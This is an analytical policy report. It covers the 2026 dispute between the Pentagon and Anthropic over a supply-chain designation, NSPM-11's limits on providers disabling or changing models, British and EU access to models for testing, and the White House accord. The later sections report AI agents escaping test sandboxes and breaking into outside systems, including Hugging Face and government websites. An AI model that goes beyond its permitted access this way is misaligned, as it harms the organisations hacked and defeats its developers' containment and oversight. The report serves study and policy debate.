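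Anthropic said Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare, a claim about reliability that engineers can test. It also argued that surveillance law was out of date. If so, an agency could stay within "all lawful uses" while doing something Congress had never considered, such as using a model to combine millions of people's commercial records into individual profiles. An obvious objection is that Congress, not a supplier, should update the law.

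A military operation worsened the disagreement. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

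Later that month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

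### Two designations and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic contested the designation under the other law before a trial judge in San Francisco.

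| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Reason for the designation, according to the court | Retaliation for the company's speech | Refusal of an essential contract term |
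| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also gave its own offices until September 2, 180 days from March 6, to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

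In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that her order left the department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means. The order did not remove the designation under the 2018 law, because only the D.C. Circuit can review that designation.

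A month later the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The timing supports this conclusion, since Anthropic was already campaigning for AI regulation while the department was content to use Claude, and officials acted the day after the company refused the contract term. But Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", and Trump's order covered every federal agency, including many with no interest in autonomous weapons. The refusal probably triggered the dispute, and hostility to Anthropic's views helps explain why the response went so far beyond one contract.

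The D.C. Circuit also excused the lack of advance notice. The 2018 law normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and hear its response, but lets it delay both steps in an urgent case. Hegseth claimed urgency in what Anthropic calls "a single conclusory sentence". The court held that any mistake was harmless because the department sent its evidence on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and confirmed the decision on June 3. By then Anthropic had been subject to the exclusion for three months.

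On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, so three examples make a rehearing plausible rather than likely. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force while the request is pending.

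### Is a provider's influence a security risk?

Anthropic says it has no back door or remote "kill switch" and cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on classified systems. The company says the department first called it a "hostile party" and later said its real worry was that Anthropic could change each new version before delivery.

These positions are compatible, because a company can have no control over an installed copy and still decide, through training, how the next version will behave. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority thought the department could not avoid the problem by keeping old versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

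An agency can test a new version before installing it and keep the old one if the new one is worse. But if it keeps the old one, it would soon be at a considerable disadvantage against an adversary using the newest models. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, after a year the newest models can handle tasks almost six times as long (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

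The government also argued that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting a company's private view of morality, could endanger troops and civilians, according to Lawfare. A refusal during an operation could do this. However, every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests and changes them between versions, so the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google. The department singled out Anthropic because the company would not agree to the contract term.

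The legal question was whether openly restricting a product counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so the definition depends on what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She read "manipulate" in light of the other words in the list, as meaning deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

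Both readings have some support in the text. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the rest. But "otherwise manipulate" suggests acts similar to those named before it, and a contractual restriction is hardly similar to sabotage. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the record of Congress's deliberations also counts against the majority, which relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

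Henderson's practical objection is more persuasive. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade association that represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, likewise objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but its concern follows directly from the majority's definition.

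Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have ended the department's own contracts, but other contractors could still have used Claude in the systems they built for the military. The majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use by each contractor. The department did not have to show why a narrower rule, such as one barring Claude only from systems that troops rely on in combat, would not work.

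The government's behaviour weakens its case. Judge Lin observed that the Pentagon continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was still using Anthropic's Mythos to test military networks in August. But a model's refusal during a network test mainly delays the testers, whereas a refusal during a combat operation could get people killed. The department could therefore reasonably trust Anthropic's models for network testing but not for combat, although this is also an argument for a narrower exclusion.

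The ruling also creates a problem for contractors. The designation bars them from using Claude on defence contracts, but a software company may use the same programming tools for military and civilian customers. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic could therefore lose civilian business even though the designation is limited to military work.

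### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, two days after the department confirmed Anthropic's designation. The memorandum covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It instructs those agencies rather than companies, so it will affect providers mainly through contracts. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the memorandum's general policies will become contract requirements.

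Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) matters most to providers. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company is able to "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

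The grammar leaves it unclear whether government approval would also allow a company to disable a system. On a strict reading, approval matters only for changes, and a company must never be able to switch a system off. A looser reading would let a company do either with permission. This is more practical, because someone has to be able to shut down a malfunctioning system, and the provider may be best placed to do it.

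The memorandum does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". A provider that could not disable an installed model could satisfy section 2(c) and still ask for a contract that excluded autonomous weapons. Hegseth made the demand that Anthropic refused, and the memorandum did not extend it to the intelligence agencies.

Section 2(c) also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Reliable" means that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. If Anthropic was right that Claude was not safe enough to choose and attack targets, this requirement would be a reason for the department not to use it for that purpose. But a provider could not enforce the requirement in court, because under section 7 the memorandum creates no enforceable rights for companies.

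Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is a subcontractor. An agency may end a contract "for default", which treats the company as at fault, or "for convenience", which does not. One refusal to accept a new contract term would not easily count as a repeated pattern, but the memorandum sets no minimum number of incidents and no procedure for a company to respond.

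Agencies can waive this rule for up to a year, for example to meet an operational need or test a model. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The NSA could in principle use such a waiver to keep testing a model from a company whose contracts it would otherwise have to end.

The memorandum is also meant to make agencies less dependent on any single company. Section 4(a) directs them to update their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". An agency with a second model ready is less exposed if the first provider refuses a task, goes out of business or withdraws its product. This policy addresses the department's worry about dependence without requiring anyone to label a supplier a threat.

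Section 4(c) directs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The memorandum leaves the form of help open, but it may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, protecting data centres, and joint red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. This help could be valuable because few companies can defend themselves alone against a foreign intelligence service. It also gives the government a close view of a company's weaknesses and employees, which a provider in a dispute with the Pentagon might be reluctant to allow.

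Civil liberties groups object mainly that the memorandum does little to limit the agencies themselves. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following the law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service". The surveillance ban would not have resolved the dispute with Anthropic, which concerned surveillance that might be lawful.

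### What integration support involves

Before federal agencies can put government data into a cloud service such as OpenAI's, the provider normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP. The provider documents how it protects data, an assessor checks those protections, and officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk. After authorisation, the provider must keep reporting vulnerabilities and significant changes. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so authorisation does not allow an agency to use the service for classified work.

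The agency still has to connect the service to its own systems. It decides who gets an account, which files and programs the model can access, and how long to keep records of its use. Staff test the model on their own tasks, because a high score on public benchmarks does not show that it can read the agency's forms or follow its procedures. The provider's engineers help connect databases, write standing instructions and investigate failures. They may have to repeat some of this work for each new model, because instructions that suit one version can work badly with the next.

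Purchasing, security checks and integration all take time. Federal customers got GPT-5.6 through the authorised service a month after the public did, and had it for about a month at most before GPT-6 Astra replaced it as OpenAI's best model. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 is meant to close this gap for national security staff, but rules that speed up purchasing will help only if security checks and integration also get faster.

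Installing a model on a classified network takes more work than using a hosted service, and it changes who controls the model. A hosted model runs on computers operated by the provider or a cloud company, and the provider can update it for everyone at once. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so cleared staff must bring in a copy, install it on approved machines and repeat the process for every update. The provider may see neither the requests nor the answers. A contractor such as Palantir may also build the system that soldiers use, which leaves the provider even less involved in the operation. This protects the government from a sudden shutdown, but the provider may not learn about a serious failure unless someone reports it.

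An agency that follows the instruction to use several vendors must do much of this work for each one. It can avoid some of the repetition by building its own tests and data connections that work with any model. The providers would still need to supply engineers, some with security clearances, and smaller companies may have trouble finding them.

### Patching, restricting and withdrawing a model

Section 2(c) is easiest to satisfy on an isolated network, where the agency can check that the provider has no connection to the model. It is much harder to satisfy with a hosted service, because a company that runs the servers can switch them off even if its contract forbids it. If agencies interpret the clause literally, they will need their own copies of the models for important missions, and providers will have to accept a greater risk of theft.

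Even a routine repair could conflict with a contract that required approval for every material change. When CAISI reported an attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Under such a contract, a similar fix might have to wait for an official's signature while attackers used the flaw. The memorandum does not define "materially". Agencies could avoid the delay by approving urgent security fixes in advance, on condition that the provider reports them immediately and can reverse them.

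Some fixes also make a model less useful. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too. A military team searching for flaws in its own software could fairly complain that such a change degraded the system. The provider could keep a separate version for the government, but it would have to maintain and test both, and the government's version would remain vulnerable to the jailbreak.

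The conflict is greater when a provider wants to restrict a customer. Companies normally suspend accounts that break their rules, but under section 2(c), a provider that suspected an agency of illegal surveillance could not cut off a system the agency depended on. It could report its suspicion to officials and perhaps decline to renew the contract. If the system ran on an isolated network, the provider would probably never have enough evidence to suspect illegal use.

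A provider might also discover a dangerous defect and want to withdraw the model. The government has a strong argument for making the final decision, because the company cannot know whether troops are relying on the model at that moment. But the company may understand the defect much better than the agency. A workable contract would require the provider to disclose the defect at once and the agency to decide by a fixed deadline, with a second vendor's model ready as a replacement. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to have a second model but does not explain how they should handle a provider's warning.

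The memorandum protects agencies' access only from interruption by companies and adversaries, but another part of the government can also interrupt it. In June, the Commerce Department's export control order led to a two-week loss of Mythos 5. The letter that ended the loss restored access for federal agencies as well as companies.

### The deadlines in September and October

NSPM-11 set 11 tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

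- **By September 3:** an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for access to computing power.
- **By October 3:** new purchasing procedures, the security partnerships with companies, shared data and models, a reserve of outside experts, a training curriculum, a joint strategy for managing risk, and standard testing methods.

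It is unclear which of these deadlines the agencies met. Officials could have finished the classified annex on time without telling anyone outside the government. The risk strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication, so they could have been on time even if neither was public in October. The weapons directive would be the easiest to check, because the current version is public.

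The department may not be able to do all this quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 3 of the Pentagon's 10 authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February, according to Bot Mutiny. On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The announcement shows that autonomous weapons were a priority, but it doesn't establish whether the department had finished the rules for using them.

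For providers, the October deadline on purchasing matters most. Until agencies publish standard contract terms, a company cannot know how much notice it must give before a change, who can approve an urgent fix, or whether refusing a particular use would count towards a "pattern of conduct".

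## Access for Britain and the European Union

American companies build most of the models that Britain and the European Union want to examine. Britain relies on agreements with those companies. These agreements have given its testers early and deep access, but Britain cannot enforce them. The EU relies on a binding law, though it mainly covers models already on the market.

### How AISI gets its models

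The British government set up AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside its science and technology department. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to submit a model or postpone a launch. The main reason for a company to cooperate is to have a skilled outside team look for flaws before criminals find them. AISI lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

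By early 2024, AISI was testing models before their release. Its arrangements vary by company. Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum in December 2025. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards, and on how society can withstand misuse. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

OpenAI gave AISI deep access between May and August 2025, when they worked together on the safeguards that stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. According to CyberScoop, the company supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the AI systems it uses to monitor safety. A tester who knows the internal policy can tell whether a bad answer breaks the company's rules or reveals a gap in them.

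Britain's institute also agreed with its US counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Despite the agreement, the White House tried to restrict British access two years later.

The public cannot easily tell which companies cooperate. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This policy may reassure companies, but it also protects any company that refuses to give early access.

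Some politicians want testing to be required by law rather than voluntary. In a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's early testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and she raised calls for compulsory vetting. It is unclear whether AISI had early access to Grok, so her example is a better argument against relying on voluntary access than against AISI's testing.

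### The request to let American agencies go first

In early September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason at the time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, after AISI had tested it with the model's hacking classifiers switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

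A likely explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

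Two days before Politico's report, the companies had released three more models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to these models. After release, AISI could use them like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on.

A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", apparently referring to American agencies examining models before other governments do. Executive Order 14409 partly supports that account, since it gives the US government access to covered models before "other trusted partners". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this arrangement as an exclusive American preview. But the order doesn't mention foreign governments, and in 2024, under the previous administration, the United States and Britain tested models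 together. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is compatible with the official's statement only if American agencies had already examined that model.

### The arguments for and against going first

The administration's stated reason was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. This applies the reasoning behind Project Glasswing to the government's own software, since whoever has the model first can start repairing flaws before others can exploit them.

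Every additional tester also increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators often work with safeguards reduced, so a stolen password could give an intruder a more dangerous version of the model than the public one. AISI had a security problem in the summer, when AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. In October it described changes to its test environment and the work that remained. The incident does not appear in the public accounts of the American request, but it gives officials a concrete reason for caution.

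However, the risk of a leak from AISI doesn't clearly justify giving the US government access first, since AISI would eventually receive the same model. A delay helps only if the US government fixes important flaws in the meantime or AISI becomes more secure. The companies themselves may be easier targets, and keeping a model from AISI wouldn't make them more secure. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies "do not have security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the ...".

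Testing in strict sequence would also leave AISI very little time. American agencies may have a covered model for 30 days under the executive order. If AISI then took 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, the two reviews would last 58 calendar days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, and a company releasing models at that pace would probably launch before AISI had finished. Testing in parallel would let both governments examine the model within a month.

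The strongest objection to excluding AISI is that companies lose the expertise of a team with a record of finding problems they missed, as it did with GPT-5.6's safeguards.

The public would also lose its best independent source of information about these models. CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since the pause in June, whereas AISI publishes enough detail for outsiders to question its conclusions. The US government also uses these models in its own operations, and a second government's results would help show whether that interest had influenced an American assessment. AISI is not fully independent either, because it works with the NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ.

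National security is a reasonable argument for a short head start when a model has a new and dangerous ability, but a weak one for the blanket policy the official described. That policy covers every new frontier model, whatever its abilities, and the public accounts mention no deadline after which AISI would get access.

### Whether AISI has regained access

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position, so American companies could again give their models to AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher says the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Narayan. Butcher calls the original instruction an order, while the other accounts call it a request.

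Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. It is unclear whether American agencies still get access first. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

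OpenAI has since given AISI its newest model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled, access that ordinary customers do not get. AISI published the results on December 1, after the model's release, and they do not show when it first received the model.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. AISI's blog listed no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 up to late October. AISI's December assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro used Mythos 5 for comparison, although Anthropic had released two newer versions by then. AISI may have tested those versions without publishing the results, so the comparison does not show that it lacked access to them.

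Britain has also tried to become less vulnerable to attacks that use AI. Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems, and said two pilots with frontier models had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. According to Butcher, Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power suppliers, report security breaches related to AI. The amendments would not give AISI a right to test anyone's model.

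### What the AI Act lets the European Commission do

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The table summarises the four main articles.

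| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation that the Act requires, and other information | It needs the material to check whether the provider is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
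| 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

"Systemic risk" means a danger from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, safety or security. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

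The Commission would normally begin an inquiry by requesting documents under Article 91. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. The Commission may first hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the company. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information, or warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk.

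If the documents are not enough to settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and can then do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. The article mentions source code but not weights, although its phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" may be broad enough to include them. This matters because a model's abilities are mostly in its weights. Source code can reveal how a classifier decides what to block, but evaluators have to run the model to find out what it can do.

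Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider may offer its own remedy in dialogue with the Commission, which can make that promise binding. A company can be fined for ignoring the Commission's request, even though the Act calls it a "request". ONCD's request about AISI carried no legal penalty.

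### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

- 3 per cent of turnover: 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million
- fixed amount: €15 million
- maximum fine: €600 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level, the fixed amount applies and can be a much larger share of a company's turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is 15 per cent of that.

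These figures are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted when it sets a fine. It must also let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. OpenAI had no comparable procedure during the GPT-5.6 preview.

A company can be fined for refusing access even if its model turns out to be safe. Without this rule, a provider with something to hide might prefer to refuse access. A very profitable company could still decide that a fine costs less than revealing its methods, but the Commission could then also try to restrict the model under Article 93.

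### Which models the law reaches

The Commission is in a weaker position than AISI before a model's release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On the most natural reading, the Commission cannot demand an unreleased model just to test it early, whereas AISI does such testing by agreement.

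Companies can also keep a model outside the EU. The Act applies to American providers when they put a model on the European market, but Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission would have struggled to demand access to a product that nobody in the EU could buy. Around that time, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5, so the EU too depended on a company's choice for access.

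A restricted version may still be covered by the law if the provider sells a public version of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two products still share one underlying model. Because Article 92 covers the model, the Commission could argue that it may also test Fable's abilities with the safeguards removed.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

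The first known use of the new powers concerns incidents, disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AI agents left their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

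These steps follow the Act's order, from questions to possible further action. If the October questions were a formal request under Article 91, an incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine. An investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover the tests because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's release. The EU wanted companies to be able to experiment without meeting all the requirements for a finished product. If an agent escapes from a laboratory test of an unreleased model, the company can plausibly argue that the test was part of its research.

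The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached another organisation's computers. But an accidental escape does not fit that definition well, since the company meant to keep the agent contained.

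The Commission has a better argument where the model was already on sale in Europe. The exemption covers work done before release, so it is hard to apply to later tests of the same model. The provider's duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents would apply. The two sides could still disagree about what counts as a "serious incident", which the Act defines by results such as serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A hack that exposed a weakness but caused little damage might not qualify.

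The outcome of the cases could therefore depend on when each test was run and when each model was released. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap, because companies run many of their most dangerous tests before launch, and a hack by an unreleased model harms its victim just as much as one by a released model. Other laws, such as those against unauthorised access to computers, may apply even if the AI Act does not.

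### What a legal power adds and what it needs

The Commission has the legal power to investigate a company that does not want to cooperate. AISI can test only what companies agree to provide, and a company is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result. The Commission can also require a change after finding a serious risk, whereas AISI can only advise.

The power is less secure when it conflicts with American law. If the Commerce Department again restricted foreigners' access to a model, as it did in June, the provider would need an American licence to let European evaluators use it, but the EU might fine it for refusing them. The provider could argue that it had no choice, or it could withdraw the model from the EU. Washington would therefore find it harder to stop an EU request than a British agreement, but the EU cannot completely escape the dependence that Narayan described.

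The Commission can use fines to force a company to open an interface to its model, but it also needs skilled evaluators, because unskilled testing can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's staff and budget give a rough idea of what regular testing of frontier models requires.

Outside experts could fill some of the gap. The Commission must appoint experts who are independent of AI providers, which protects the results but excludes many people with recent experience of frontier models. The Commission can also use other institutions' methods. AISI has made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation tools. The most sensitive tests would still need secure facilities, because the Commission must protect source code and trade secrets.

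Companies may also help less when the tester can fine them. Anthropic says its close contact with British and American testers helped them find some of the more complex flaws. A provider under investigation is more likely to answer through lawyers and supply only what the request specifies. The Act's optional dialogue may preserve some informal help, but engineers will probably be more careful when their remarks could become evidence.

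A company can also replace a model before legal procedures are finished. Between the Commission's reported questions in October and the investigations planned for December, Anthropic replaced Fable and Mythos 5.1 with version 5.2. Evidence about an older model can still support a fine, but to prevent harm from the models people are using, the Commission may need to request access to each new version.

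## The White House accord and outside auditors

The testing agreements, the June executive order and the GPT-5.6 preview all concerned models that companies were selling or about to sell. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from tests at several of the same companies. Officials then began to ask how a company controls its models before anyone outside the company can use them.

### Agents that left their tests

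An AI agent carries out a task by running commands on a computer. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep those commands away from real systems. During internal testing at OpenAI, models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this incident as its main example in arguing for closer outside scrutiny.

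*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further cases that companies revealed in September, some involving government websites. Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

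The models were doing work their own developers had assigned when the developers' barriers failed. None of the companies blamed an outsider with a jailbreak. Models have also gone beyond their permitted targets during AISI's testing, so sending a model to an agency creates another place from which it could escape.

The European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about how they contain their models. The White House asked the industry to police itself.

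### Why a review before release comes too late

A company can use a new model internally long before selling it. Developers increasingly use their best models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own AI research, according to Charnock and colleagues. An agent doing this work may have access to the company's code, computers and passwords. The 30-day government review under the August framework starts when a version is nearly ready for release, so it cannot prevent a model from escaping before then. The review would not cover a model that the company kept for its own use.

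The review also covers only part of the problem. Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. They can measure how well the model breaks out of a sandbox they built, but they can't tell whether the company's own sandbox would contain it or whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

A short test can also miss rare behaviour that still happens often enough inside the company to matter. Suppose a company's agents try to get around their restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks will probably see no attempts, but if the agents carry out a million tasks a day inside the company, they will make about 100. The developer's own logs can therefore contain evidence that an outside test is unlikely to produce.

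Capability tests still help, because they can show that a model is very good at hacking and needs stronger containment. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra was this kind of warning. But the warning is useful for containment only if it comes early in training, when usually only the developer has the model.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord's name follows an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era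 of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The terms fit on one page. They say that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
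2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
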